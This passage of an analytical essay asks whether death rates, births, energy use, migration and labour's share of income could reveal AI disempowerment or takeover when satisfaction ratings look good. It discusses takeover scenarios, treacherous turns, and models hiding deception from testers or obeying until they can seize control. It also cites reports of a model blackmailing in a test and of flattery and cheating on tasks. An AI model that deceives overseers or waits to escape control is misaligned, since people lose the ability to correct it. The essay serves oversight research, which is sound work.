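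The interviewers would have to choose the addresses from a paper map, perhaps with dice, because a machine that chose them could keep the interviewers away from places where people were dying. They would also have to write the answers on paper and add them up by hand. They would need to ask neighbours and relatives about people who had lived alone, since nobody would be left in those homes to report the death.

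People can check electricity use in a similar way on a small scale. Someone who turns everything else off and runs a 2-kilowatt heater for an hour should see the meter rise by 2 kilowatt-hours. This can show that a household meter is accurate, but nobody can add up a nation's electricity use by hand.

Physical capital is harder still to interpret. In Christiano's story, people who take apart a suspicious factory find huge numbers of robots and components that they don't understand. They can follow a part along the supply chain, but they can't tell whether it will end up in a consumer product or a weapon. People could count such factories for years after losing any idea of what the factories were for, whereas they don't need that kind of expertise to recognise a death.

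Foreign observers could help if some countries kept control of their AI systems. One participant in a discussion of Christiano's scenarios imagined AI taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI stayed under human control. Japanese researchers could then reconstruct American mortality from abroad, as American researchers once did for the Soviet Union. They would need instruments that the American AI systems couldn't corrupt, and refugees or travellers to interview.

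Hand checks also require people who know how to do them. Clarke expects schools of medicine and law to close if AI does most of the work of doctors and lawyers, and the same could happen to the training of statisticians and registrars. Keeping a yearly paper survey going would be much easier than inventing one in an emergency. But a survey that takes a month would be too slow for the end of the 2021 story, in which the machines act faster than people can follow. It would be much more useful for detecting absolute disempowerment, where deaths would rise over years.

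### Comparing the scenarios

The entries below show what an accurate count would find early in, midway through and at the end of each scenario, in that order. The births column is inference, because the texts describing these scenarios make no predictions about births.

| Scenario | Ratings and reports | Deaths | Births | Capital and energy | Gap in deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow loss through proxies | Good, good, good | Low, low, low or rising | Unclear throughout | Rising throughout | Possible, in the worse versions |
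| Christiano's 2021 story | Good, good, good but false | Low, low, possibly everyone | Normal, normal, possibly none | Rising throughout, for purposes nobody understands | Only at the end, when no record would show it |
| Relative disempowerment | Good, good, good | Low, low, low | Unclear throughout | Rising throughout, mostly for AI | No |
| Absolute disempowerment | Good, good or mixed, unclear | Low, rising, high | Normal, falling, low | Total rising, household energy use falling | Yes, from midway |
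| Sudden betrayal | Good, good, terrible | Low, low, suddenly high | Normal, normal, low | Rising, rising, damaged or seized | No, both change together |
| Bloodless takeover | Good, good, unclear | Low, low, low at first | Normal, normal, unclear | Rising throughout | No |
| Siren world | Good, good, good | Low, low, low if people checked them | Good if people checked them | Good if people checked them | Only if people didn't check deaths |

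Births don't separate these scenarios well, and they have been falling for decades in most rich countries for reasons that have little to do with AI. Total capital and energy use are even less helpful because they rise in almost every scenario and would also rise if AI were going well.

Death rates are more useful, but only in some scenarios. Absolute disempowerment predicts a gap that people could find while they still had years to respond. Slow loss through proxies might produce one, depending on which version is right. In the 2021 story, the gap appears too late to be useful. Relative disempowerment and both kinds of takeover predict no gap.

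## How much should a gap, or its absence, change one's mind?

Suppose a medical test comes out positive for 90% of people who have a disease and 9% of people who don't. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90 ÷ 9, or 10. To use it, a doctor multiplies:

> odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

If 1 person in 100 has the disease, the odds start at 1 to 99 and a positive result raises them to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. The result is strong evidence, but the patient is still probably healthy. Similarly, a rising death rate can be strong evidence that AI is going badly and still leave that unlikely, even for someone who takes "looks fine" scenarios seriously.

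### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Someone starts 80% confident that AI is going well. They give a 10% chance to a failure that raises deaths while ratings stay good, and a 10% chance to a failure that doesn't change the number of deaths. They then look at a satisfaction rating and a death rate, each of which can be good or bad.

| | Going well | Failure with a gap | Failure without a gap |
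|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a good rating | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Probability after a good rating | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a good death rate | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Probability after a good death rate | 84% | 6% | 10% |
| Probability after a bad death rate | 57% | 36% | 7% |

The good rating doesn't change the probabilities because it is equally likely in all three cases. For the good death rate, the person multiplies each case's starting probability by the chance of a good death rate in that case, which gives 0.72, 0.05 and 0.09. These add up to 0.86, and dividing each by 0.86 gives the percentages in the table. For a bad death rate, the products are 0.08, 0.05 and 0.01.

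A bad reading is five times as likely in a failure with a gap as in a healthy world. A good reading is only 1.8 times as likely in a healthy world as in a failure with a gap, so a bad reading should change this person's mind more than a good one. Even after a bad reading, though, the most likely explanation is that AI is going well and deaths rose for some other reason.

Good hard data are evidence against only the kind of failure that produces a gap. After ten good readings in a row, if each were independent, the probability of that failure would drop to about 0.03%. The probability of a failure without a gap would rise slightly, from 10% to 11%, because some of the probability removed from the first kind would shift to it. More good readings would never bring it below 10%.

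Ten good years are also weaker evidence than this suggests, because they aren't independent. A slow failure that hasn't started killing people will leave the death rate good this year and probably next year too. For the same reason, the 50% is the most doubtful number in the table. If an early-stage failure leaves an 85% chance of a good death rate, a good reading lowers the probability of failure only from 10% to 9.5%.

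### How many deaths would anyone notice?

*Mortality in the United States*, by Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), gives a provisional count of 3,094,593 American deaths in 2025. All three work for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that collects death certificates. *United States Life Tables, 2024*, by Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), gives the latest official life expectancy, which is 79.0 years for 2024. Demographers told CNN that life expectancy probably reached a record high in 2025, according to *US life expectancy on track to reach record high*, by McPhillips (2026).

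Life expectancy is how long newborns would live on average if death rates at every age stayed as they were in a given year. From 2010 to 2019 it stayed between 78.6 and 78.9 years. Yearly changes ranged from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. A fall of 0.3 years would be larger than any in that decade, so it is a reasonable choice for the smallest change that would stand out.

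The number of extra deaths needed for that depends on the age at which people die. For 100,000 newborns, a loss of 0.3 years each adds up to 30,000 years of life. By Arias and colleagues' figures, someone who dies at 40 loses 41 years and someone who dies at 80 loses 9.4, so reaching that total would take about 730 extra deaths at 40 or 3,200 at 80. Scaled up to the number of Americans of those ages, that is very roughly 35,000 extra deaths a year at 40 or 110,000 at 80.

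The latest yearly change gives a figure in between. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports that life expectancy rose by 0.6 years from 2023 to 2024 while the age-adjusted death rate fell by 3.8%. At that ratio, 0.3 years corresponds to 1.9% of deaths, or about 59,000. In 2025, 48,789 Americans died by suicide. If AI raised that number by half in one year, national life expectancy would not clearly show it.

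These estimates also assume a decade as calm as the 2010s. During the pandemic, life expectancy fell by 1.8 years in 2020 and 0.6 in 2021, then rose by 1.1, 0.9 and 0.6 over the next three years. If AI had lowered the 2024 figure by 0.3 years, the rise without AI would have been 0.9 years, and nobody could have detected AI's effect from the total.

A slow harm can become large without ever producing a bad year. American life expectancy rose by 1.7 years between 2001 and 2010, but by only 0.1 in the next nine years. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have been about 1.6 years higher by 2019, yet it never fell by more than 0.2 in a single year. A comparison with the earlier trend would have found this shortfall where a test for sudden falls would not, but it assumes that the trend should have continued.

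### Delay and cause

Counting deaths is now fairly quick. The CDC first put deaths in 2024 at 3,072,039, using records it had received by June 2025, and its final count was 627 higher. Accidental deaths take longer to investigate, so early figures for them are less complete.

The harm may take much longer to appear. In 1900 American women could expect to live 2.0 years longer than men, and by 1975 the difference was 7.8 years. Arias and colleagues attribute the increase to heart disease and lung cancer among men, who started smoking earlier and in larger numbers than women. If AI damages health by keeping people indoors or alone, most of the deaths might also come decades later.

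Death certificates don't list AI as a cause of death. The smoking figures were informative partly because women provided a comparison group, and researchers could similarly compare places or age groups that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late. But early adopters tend to be richer and better educated, and would probably live longer even without AI.

Narrower data can reveal much smaller harms. Suicides numbered 49,316 in 2023, 48,824 in 2024 and 48,789 in 2025. The largest recent yearly change was a rise of about 2,200 in 2021, so an increase of 3,000 would stand out. That is less than a tenth of the smallest number of extra deaths that would be visible in life expectancy. An analyst who suspected that chatbots were driving people to suicide would learn very little from total deaths and should look at suicides among heavy chatbot users, or at least among the young.

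Other changes can still hide harm from AI. Deaths among Americans aged 15 to 24 fell from 33,711 in 2023 to 29,953 in 2024 and 27,750 in 2025. If AI had caused a thousand more deaths in that age group in 2025, the total would still have fallen by about 1,200. The decline in drug overdoses probably explains much of the improvement among younger adults.

Narrow data also produce more false alarms. An analyst who checks 100 series, each of which crosses its limit by chance one year in twenty, should expect five false alarms a year. The increase in deaths from nutritional deficiencies may be one. Life expectancy rose in 2024 but would have risen more without increases in some causes of death, and nutritional deficiencies accounted for 33% of that negative effect. Recorded deaths from malnutrition had been rising since before ChatGPT existed, mostly among the very old, and doctors may simply have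 become more likely to diagnose it, so the increase may not be a sign that people can no longer afford food.

### Harmless reasons for a gap

In 2025 the number of American deaths rose by about 22,000, even though the death rate fell in every age group, because the population had grown and aged. The median age of Americans rose from 28.1 in 1970 to 37.2 in 2010, according to the CDC, so a comparison of total deaths with satisfaction ratings over those years would have produced a gap that merely reflected an older population. Adjusting for age solves most of this problem.

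Changes of definition are harder to spot. Among Americans of more than one race, the death rate appeared to fall by 44% in 2025, from 333.9 to 187.3 per 100,000, while the number of deaths rose from 16,782 to 17,082. The Census Bureau had changed how it built its population estimates, so the deaths were divided by a much larger number of people.

Ahmad and colleagues warn that this change may distort the death rates of small racial groups in particular, but it seems to affect the rates for old people too. Dividing deaths by death rates shows that the figures assume about 6.2 million Americans aged 85 and over in 2023, 6.4 million in 2024 and 7.0 million in 2025. The group grew by 4% in the first year and 9% in the second, which is hard to explain by ageing alone. If it had grown by 4% again, its death rate would have fallen by about 3% in 2025, instead of the reported 8%. So the new estimates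 may account for some of the fall in the national death rate to a record low. The improvement among younger adults is more certain, because the number of deaths also fell, from 57,827 to 51,738 among people aged 25 to 34.

A death rate is only as reliable as the population estimate used to calculate it. Better registration of deaths can also make health appear to worsen, as it probably did for Soviet infants.

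Soft indicators can shift because people's expectations do. Amartya Sen pointed out in 2002 that people in Kerala, the Indian state with the highest life expectancy, reported more illness than people in Bihar, where life expectancy was much lower. Keralans had more schooling and more access to doctors, so they were more likely to recognise an illness and to think that something could be done about it. A population whose health got worse could keep giving the same ratings if it came to expect less, even if no AI system was flattering people.

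Each of these makes a bad reading more likely in a healthy world, so a bad reading is weaker evidence of failure. In the worked example, a healthy world had a 10% chance of producing a bad death rate. If harmless causes raise that chance to 30%, both in a healthy world and in a failure without a gap, a bad reading leaves a 75% probability of a healthy world, 16% of a failure with a gap and 9% of a failure without one. With the original 10%, a bad reading raised the probability of a failure with a gap to 36%.

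### Midlife deaths in a growing economy

Some gaps are real but have nothing to do with AI. In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that the death rate among white non-Hispanic Americans aged 45 to 54 had fallen by about 2% a year for two decades, then risen by about half a percent a year from the late 1990s to 2013. American economic output grew by roughly 30% while the death rate was rising. In other rich countries, the death rate kept falling. Drug and alcohol poisoning, suicide and liver disease accounted for most of the American rise. Case and Deaton calculated that about half a million deaths would not have happened if the earlier decline had continued.

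Addictive painkillers explain part of this. Case and Deaton later also blamed the loss of good jobs for people without degrees, an explanation other economists dispute. A monitoring system that treated any gap between output and deaths as a sign of AI failure would have raised a false alarm around 2000, though deceptive machines had not caused the gap.

The statistician Andrew Gelman found that even this increase had a partly harmless explanation. As the baby boomers moved through the 45–54 group, its average age rose, which pushed up its death rate. Correcting for this removed much of the increase, but it did not explain why the rate had stopped falling while other countries' rates kept falling.

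National life expectancy did not reveal the problem, since it rose from 76.7 years in 1999 to 78.8 in 2013. The death records were public throughout, but the trend took more than a decade to become widely known. Meanwhile, middle-aged white Americans were reporting worse health, more pain and more mental distress in surveys. Output stayed good, while self-reports got worse along with deaths. A "looks fine" failure should differ, because the self-reports would stay good too.

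### Can doom be tested?

Barnett and colleagues argue, partly from everyday experience, that Yudkowsky and Soares's AI doom stories can't be falsified. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Barnett and colleagues think the theory most naturally predicts such plotting. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily today's models could be made to behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had been compatible with this all along.

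One reply is that a hostile AI would have no reason to show itself yet. In S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line commentary, the answer is that no current model could survive without people or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying. Holden Karnofsky develops the idea further in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. He compares AI testing to professional cycling, where Lance Armstrong won seven Tours de France and seemed unusually clean until investigators uncovered his doping programme. If researchers change how they train a model and then find less deception, the model may have become more honest. It may also have got better at deceiving them, or at judging when they would catch it. (Karnofsky notes that his wife is president of Anthropic.)

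Karnofsky illustrates the danger that Bostrom calls a treacherous turn with King Lear, whose older daughters flattered him until he had divided his kingdom. The possibility of such a turn is a good reason to treat a model's good behavior as weak evidence of safety. But it isn't evidence of danger, so it gives people who began by thinking doom unlikely no reason to change their minds.

The dispute over existing evidence is harder to settle. Yudkowsky and Soares list incidents such as a model attempting blackmail in a test and ChatGPT flattering its users, and argue that this is what you would expect if AI systems had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that people blackmail and flatter too, so a theory of "human drives" fits better. S.K. responds that some models have a strange fascination with spirals, which few people share. Neither side had said beforehand which behaviours would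 count as alien, so each could fit the incidents to its own theory.

A commenter on a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected that they would accept only empirical evidence and so dismissed arguments without considering them. This is somewhat unfair, because Barnett and colleagues spend several pages on the arguments, and they ask only for some evidence for the theory that predicts an unfriendly superintelligence, not to see one. They also accept that flattery and cheating on tasks are real problems that could get worse. Christiano's slow scenario begins with such problems, so their complaint about the lack of evidence has less force against it than against a theory of sudden extinction.

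The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it rules something out. Einstein's theory implied that the sun would bend starlight by a particular amount, and astronomers could have found a different amount during the eclipse of 1919. By contrast, Popper thought Alfred Adler's psychology could explain equally well why one man would drown a child and another would die trying to save it. By this standard, "AI will go badly, though everything may look good until then" is a weak claim, because good results before then can't count against it. "Once AI does most of the work, people will become too poor to stay healthy" is a risky prediction, because death rates could contradict it.

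Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, sets a stricter standard than this. She holds that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed a fault, had there been one. In the worked example, a good death rate supports the claim that no failure is raising deaths, but that claim would have passed half the time even if it were false. The death rate barely tests the claim that AI isn't failing in any other way, because that claim would have passed 90% of the time if false. Mayo's approach doesn't require a starting probability, so people who disagree about the original 80% can still agree on how severe a test was.

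### Writing it down first

A forecaster who wants a severe test has to choose the indicators, thresholds and dates before seeing the results, and say which scenario each one bears on. The entries below illustrate the form such a test could take, but their thresholds would need more careful work.

| Indicator | Threshold | Date | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy | Falls by 0.3 years or more in a year without an epidemic or war | Each year to 2035 | Absolute disempowerment, worse versions of slow loss through proxies |
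| US deaths at ages 25 to 34, excluding overdoses | 20% above the 2025 number | By 2030 | The same |
| Household electricity use per person | Falls 15% while national generation rises 15% | By 2032 | Early absolute disempowerment |
| National death counts | More than six months late without a stated reason | Each year to 2035 | Any failure in which somebody hides deaths |
| None of the above | No prediction | None | Relative disempowerment, sudden betrayal, bloodless takeover |

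The last row matters as much as the others. Once believers in relative disempowerment fill it in, they can't cite a rise in deaths as confirmation, and their critics can't cite low death rates as a refutation.

Past data show how often a threshold would have raised a false alarm. Between 1950 and 2024, American life expectancy fell by 0.3 years or more in four years: 1968, 1993, 2020 and 2021. That is about one year in eighteen. If such years came at random, a monitor that ran for ten years would have about a 43% chance of at least one false alarm. This is why the first row excludes epidemics. But in 1993 influenza and AIDS both contributed to the fall, and people could argue for a long time about whether that was an epidemic year. The forecaster should say beforehand what counts as one, perhaps by setting a number of deaths from infectious disease. (The exclusion would also cover a pandemic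 that somebody created with AI's help, though nobody would say that such a world looked fine.)

The forecaster should also decide in advance which population estimates to use, or recalculate earlier years whenever the method changes, so that a revision like the one in 2025 can't cause a false alarm or hide a real one. They should write down the probability of crossing each threshold under each scenario, as in the worked example. Readers who disagree with the starting probabilities can then use their own and work out how much the result should change their minds.

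Dates are the hardest part to set, because many of these scenarios begin only when AI does most of the work, and nobody knows when that will be. A forecaster can instead count from an event. For example, someone who expects absolute disempowerment could predict that at least one of the first three thresholds will be crossed within ten years of wages falling below 30% of national income. The prediction would remain untested if wages never fell that far, and would be wrong if they did but people were as healthy and well supplied ten years later as before.

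## Can the hard indicators look good on a bad trajectory?

A country's death rate could be measured accurately and fall every year while the country gets worse in ways its people care about. In relative disempowerment, for example, people stay rich and healthy while losing their influence. Death rates don't measure that loss, even if nobody can fake them.

### The case for counting deaths

Amartya Sen's *Mortality as an Indicator of Economic Success and Failure* (1998) makes the best-known case for judging economies by their death rates. Money is only a means to a good life, which people must be alive to enjoy. Death rates also depend on things that income figures leave out, such as medical insurance, basic schooling, orderly cities and villagers' access to modern medical advice. Comparing deaths by sex and race can also reveal inequalities that an average income would hide. A family's income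 doesn't show whether its daughters get less food and medicine than its sons, but a difference in death rates between girls and boys may.

Sen often used wartime Britain as an example. Life expectancy in England and Wales rose by more than six years in each of the two decades that included a world war, and by roughly one to four years in each of the other decades between 1901 and 1960. People had less to buy during the wars, but the government shared out food and medical care more evenly. New drugs such as penicillin also helped in the 1940s, so more even sharing probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

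Health surveys would be a poor substitute, as his comparison of Kerala and Bihar showed, and the contrast has lasted. In India's latest national health survey, 39.7% of people in Kerala said they had been ill in the past 15 days, against 9.9% in Bihar, according to Down To Earth's *Rapidly greying Kerala and Bengal have the highest number of sick people*. But CEDA, a data centre at Ashoka University, gives a life expectancy of 75.3 years in Kerala and 69.1 in Bihar, so a health minister who used the survey to decide where to send doctors would favour the state where people already live longer.

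Sen attributed the contrast to Kerala's better schooling and health care, and added that Americans report even higher rates of the same illnesses than Keralans do. But age must explain some of the difference, because Kerala has India's largest share of old people, who really are ill more often.

*Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) found that in India the odds of reporting an illness were about 1.5 times as high for people with no formal education as for those with more schooling. This is the opposite of what we would expect if Sen is right. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) used a survey from 2014 and also found that poorer people reported worse health.

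These results are compatible with Sen's comparison of the two states. Poor people everywhere could report more illness than their richer neighbours because they are sicker, while better clinics make everyone in Kerala more likely to notice an illness. Indians do seem to miss a lot of disease. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports with their own diagnostic test results and found that the reports greatly understated high blood pressure and lung disease.

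The wording of the question also matters. Srinivasan and colleagues describe how Indian surveys in the 1950s counted people as ill if they had spent at least a day in bed or couldn't carry on their normal activities. Later surveys counted any departure from physical or mental well-being, a much more subjective test. But the narrower question misses a headache that someone worked through. Sen accepted that for pain, nausea or dizziness, the feeling is part of the illness, so researchers have to ask people how they feel.

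### Wanting less

People may also rate their lives highly because they have stopped hoping for anything better. Philosophers call wishes that shrink to fit what is available "adaptive preferences". The philosopher Jon Elster compared them to Aesop's fox, which can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Sen worried that someone hungry, ill and homeless could still score well for happiness after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies".

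It is unclear how often deprivation lowers people's ambitions. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns describes a study of British people born in 1970. They could all choose to stay in education at sixteen, but past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. She also cites a review by David Clark that found only limited support for the general claim that people adapt their ambitions to deprivation. Outsiders can easily mistake a hard choice for lowered ambition. For example, a mother who turns down a better job may have nobody to look after her children.

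If people do adapt in this way, those who lost their say in how their town was run might mind for a few years, and their children might never expect to have a say. Everyone would answer surveys sincerely, and satisfaction ratings would still recover.

But Breakey argues in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that it is often wise to adapt by giving up a wish one can't fulfil. An adult who has stopped wishing to fly like a bird has lost nothing and is happier for it. The fox's error was to believe something false about the grapes. Breakey also describes people who learn that nothing they do makes any difference and stop trying, but become no happier. He takes this as a hint that people need some control over their lives and can't adapt to having none.

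If so, severe disempowerment would lower satisfaction ratings, and surveys would be a better warning than most of the scenarios assume. But relative disempowerment may not be severe enough to lower them. People could keep full control of their homes, hobbies and friendships while losing their influence over governments and companies, which most individuals have never had much of.

*Desire-fulfillment theory* quotes the economist John Harsanyi's view that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Any attempt to correct those wants gives power to whoever does the correcting. For example, an official who can dismiss people's contentment as adaptation can also dismiss their complaints as ignorance. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that theories counting only suitably improved desires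 may encourage governments to override the desires people actually have.

Harsanyi's principle also protects people from an official who cares only about the death rate. A government that locked everyone up might well lower that rate. Between 2001 and 2004, black prisoners in American state prisons died at less than half the rate of black Americans of similar ages outside, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. Prisons keep people away from cars, most guns and some of the drugs that kill them, and they provide medical care that many prisoners couldn't get at home. But people would be right to hate a government that locked them all up, so the survey would be correct even though the death rate looked good.

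### Output that serves nobody

Energy use and physical capital measure welfare less directly than deaths do, because they show what an economy uses and builds, not who benefits. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that eventually puts nearly all its effort into computing infrastructure and calculations irrelevant to anything people want. Inspectors could confirm that its power stations and data centres exist.

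One way to look for this is to separate consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of American GDP, from the rest of output. If output tripled from 100 to 300 while consumer spending rose from 70 to 90, people would be buying 29% more, but their spending would fall from 70% to 30% of output.

The falling share would be worrying if the other 210 never benefited anyone. But the share a country consumed would also fall if it were building hospitals, railways and power stations for its citizens. An analyst could tell these cases apart only later, by checking whether the new hospitals treated people. A data centre's electricity meter doesn't show what the chips are doing, so the analyst would need the operator's customer records, which are much easier to falsify.

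### Births and departures

Birth rates fall when women get schooling and contraception, and when parents no longer expect to lose children to disease. They also fall when people can't afford a home or are afraid of the future. High birth rates are ambiguous too. Romania banned most abortions in 1966, and the number of births nearly doubled the next year because women had fewer choices.

Freedom and distress can even cause the same fall in births. After the Berlin Wall opened in 1989, births in East Germany dropped from about 199,000 that year to about 79,000 in 1994. East Germans could now vote, travel and choose their careers, and many women put off having children until the ages usual in the West. But huge numbers of people had also lost their jobs, and many young adults had moved away. Life expectancy was rising at the time, so East Germany looked better off by its deaths and worse off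 by its births.

Researchers can ask people how many children they want and compare the answers with how many they have. A growing gap would suggest that something was stopping people from having the children they want. But this relies on a soft indicator to interpret a hard one, and people may come to want fewer children because they can't afford more.

Migration is better evidence of what people prefer, because moving is expensive and people rarely do it to please others. Between 1949 and August 1961, about 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West, from a population of roughly 18 million. About half were under 25. West German reception centres registered the arrivals, so the East German government couldn't hide the total. Life expectancy was about the same in both countries around 1960, so comparing death rates would not have shown what millions of people thought was wrong.

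After East Germany built the Wall, departures fell to a small fraction of what they had been. Someone who saw only the migration figures might have concluded that life had improved. Departures indicate how good life is only if people are free to leave and have somewhere different to go.

People also move for money. Migrants make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of the United Arab Emirates, where they have almost no political rights. They evidently think the wages are worth it, though many plan to return home and might object if their own country took away their vote.

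Migration could therefore test for disempowerment if some countries handed much of their government to AI and others didn't. If millions of people left the automated countries despite higher incomes there, it would be strong evidence that they valued something income figures don't measure. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push every country in the same direction, in which case nobody would have a better place to move to.

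### What people pay to stay alive

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure both how long people live and how much they value being alive. They start from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000. Then 10,000 workers together receive an extra $10 million for one extra expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, or VSL.

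Someone who enjoys life will want more money for taking the risk. So will someone so rich that another $1,000 hardly matters. Trammell and Jones express this as:

> VSL = expected well-being over the rest of a person's life ÷ well-being from one more dollar

If the VSL doubles, life may have become twice as good, or a dollar may have become half as useful. Interest rates help to separate these explanations. Suppose savings earn 5% a year and people prefer the present to the future by 1% a year out of simple impatience. They will keep saving more until an extra dollar next year is about 4% less useful to them than one today. The rate at which a dollar loses its usefulness is therefore the interest rate minus impatience, which gives:

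> growth in lifetime well-being = growth in VSL + impatience − interest rate

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, Trammell and Jones put growth in the value of a statistical life (VSL) at 6.0% a year, impatience at 1% and the interest rate at 4.7%. These figures imply that lifetime well-being grew 2.3% a year, or nearly sevenfold over the period. A second way of estimating the VSL gives about a fivefold increase. The usual method, which works from consumption and assumes that each extra dollar adds less to well-being, gives only about a doubling.

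The larger figure could be right because GDP handles new goods badly. Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the 1830s, died at 58 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. In an example from the paper, an economy produces food and string quartets. Productivity grows by 5% a year for food and 1% for quartets. As people get enough to eat, they spend more on music, and GDP growth slows towards 1%. If nobody had invented string quartets, GDP would eventually be far higher, but people would be worse off.

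The VSL can also reflect freedom, safety and a clean environment, since they make staying alive more attractive. The prisoners in the earlier example might pay less for an extra year in a cell than for one at home. Trammell and Jones suggest that the VSL could reflect some benefits of AI even if GDP misses them. By the same logic, it could also reflect some of AI's harms.

Small changes in the assumptions change the result a lot. Raising the interest rate by one percentage point lowers the annual growth rate of lifetime well-being by one point, which over 84 years divides the final figure by about 2.3. If the right interest rate is four points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime well-being has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even with the preferred numbers, lifetime well-being fell by 0.5% a year between 1980 and 2024, or about 20% in total, while American life expectancy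 rose by about five years. The fall could mean that long lives have become less enjoyable, but errors in the value of a statistical life (VSL) or the interest rate are at least as likely.

Persuasion could distort the measure too, though less easily than it distorts a rating, because people's money and lives are at stake. Suppose an AI adviser convinces the workers that their job is half as dangerous as it is. They accept $500 instead of $1,000, and an economist who uses the true death rate calculates a VSL of $5 million. If the adviser convinces them that the job is twice as dangerous as it is, they want $2,000 and the VSL rises to $20 million, so their lives would look better only because they had been frightened.

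An AI system could also change how people feel about death. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes a caveat from Trammell and Jones that the VSL may have risen partly because fewer people believe in heaven. Attachment to an AI companion could raise it too. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people came to want an AI companion more while liking it less. Such a person might pay a lot to go on living with the companion without enjoying it much.

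### Measuring influence directly

None of these indicators is designed to measure who is in charge, but Kulveit and colleagues propose several that are. For the economy, they suggest labour's share of income, AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they suggest tracking how much widely consumed content is made by people. For politics, they suggest measuring AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can understand them.

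Labour's share has the best data. In the second quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.8% of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947 and well below the 63.9% of early 2000, according to Popular Information. In the third quarter it was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector*. Fortune (2026) gave 53.8% for that earlier quarter, which implies about 52.9% now if the bureau hasn't revised it. (The series covers businesses outside farming, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give for the whole economy.)

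The share would reach 30% around 2080 if it kept falling at its average pace since 2000, or in the early 2050s at the past year's pace. But much of the fall happened before companies had significant AI. GDN Online lists weaker unions, the movement of factory jobs abroad and automation among the causes, and AI as a possible recent one.

Wages are fairly hard to misreport because employers, workers and tax offices all keep records of them. Labour's share of income is less reliable because statisticians have to decide how to classify some income. If a self-employed plumber earns $100,000, part of it is pay for work and part is a return on the van and tools, and no record shows the split. Estimates of labour's share are also revised. Indeed Hiring Lab reported a first estimate of 54.1% for early 2026, but Quartz (2026) later gave 53.7%, a revision nearly half as large as the past year's fall.

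A government could also game the measure by requiring companies to employ people who do nothing useful. Wages and labour's share of income would stay high even though the economy no longer needed the workers. Kulveit and colleagues think that people have influence largely because the economy needs them. On that view, a high labour share would no longer show that people had influence.

AI's share of GDP is much easier to dispute. Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025 put AI at either less than 1% of the size of the American economy or about the same size, depending on whether the figures are adjusted for quality.

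The share of major decisions made by AI comes closest to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about, but it may be the hardest indicator to define. Suppose an AI system recommends suppliers for 1,000 contracts, and a manager changes 20 of the recommendations and signs all the contracts. People made every decision if we count who signed, but AI made 98% of them if we count whose choice prevailed. The company's records would look the same whether the manager checked every recommendation carefully or approved most of them without reading.

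An auditor could test whether the manager's oversight is real by secretly inserting 50 bad recommendations. If the manager rejected 45, that would be good evidence that it is, but if the manager signed them all, the signatures would mean very little. This is a better test than counting signatures, but companies would have to permit it, and people would still argue about which recommendations were bad and which decisions were major.

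| Measure | What people could dispute | What it reveals about human control |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Very little, if registers are complete | Almost nothing |
| Energy and capital | Whom they serve | Almost nothing |
| Births | Why they changed | Little, unless people can choose freely |
| Migration | Whether people could leave, and why they did | Whether people would rather live elsewhere |
| Value of a statistical life | Interest rates, beliefs about risk and death | Only as much as people value having control |
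| Labour's share of income | How to divide some incomes, and what caused the change | Whether the economy still needs human work |
| Share of decisions made by AI | What counts as a decision, and who made it | Whether people are still deciding |

The measures closest to human control tend to be the easiest to dispute because control, unlike a death, is not an event. It depends on what would happen if people wanted something different. As long as an AI system does what people would have chosen anyway, nobody can tell from the results who is in control.

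People could sometimes test whether they still have control by giving an order that the system has no other reason to follow. A government might order a randomly chosen data centre to shut down for an hour and send an engineer to read its electricity meter. If the power fell to almost nothing, the order worked, and nobody could easily dispute the reading. Regular drills would reveal a gradual loss of control over the machines themselves, but they wouldn't show whether people still had any say over what the machines did the rest of the time. They also might not detect a system that was waiting for a chance to take over, because it would have every reason to obey.
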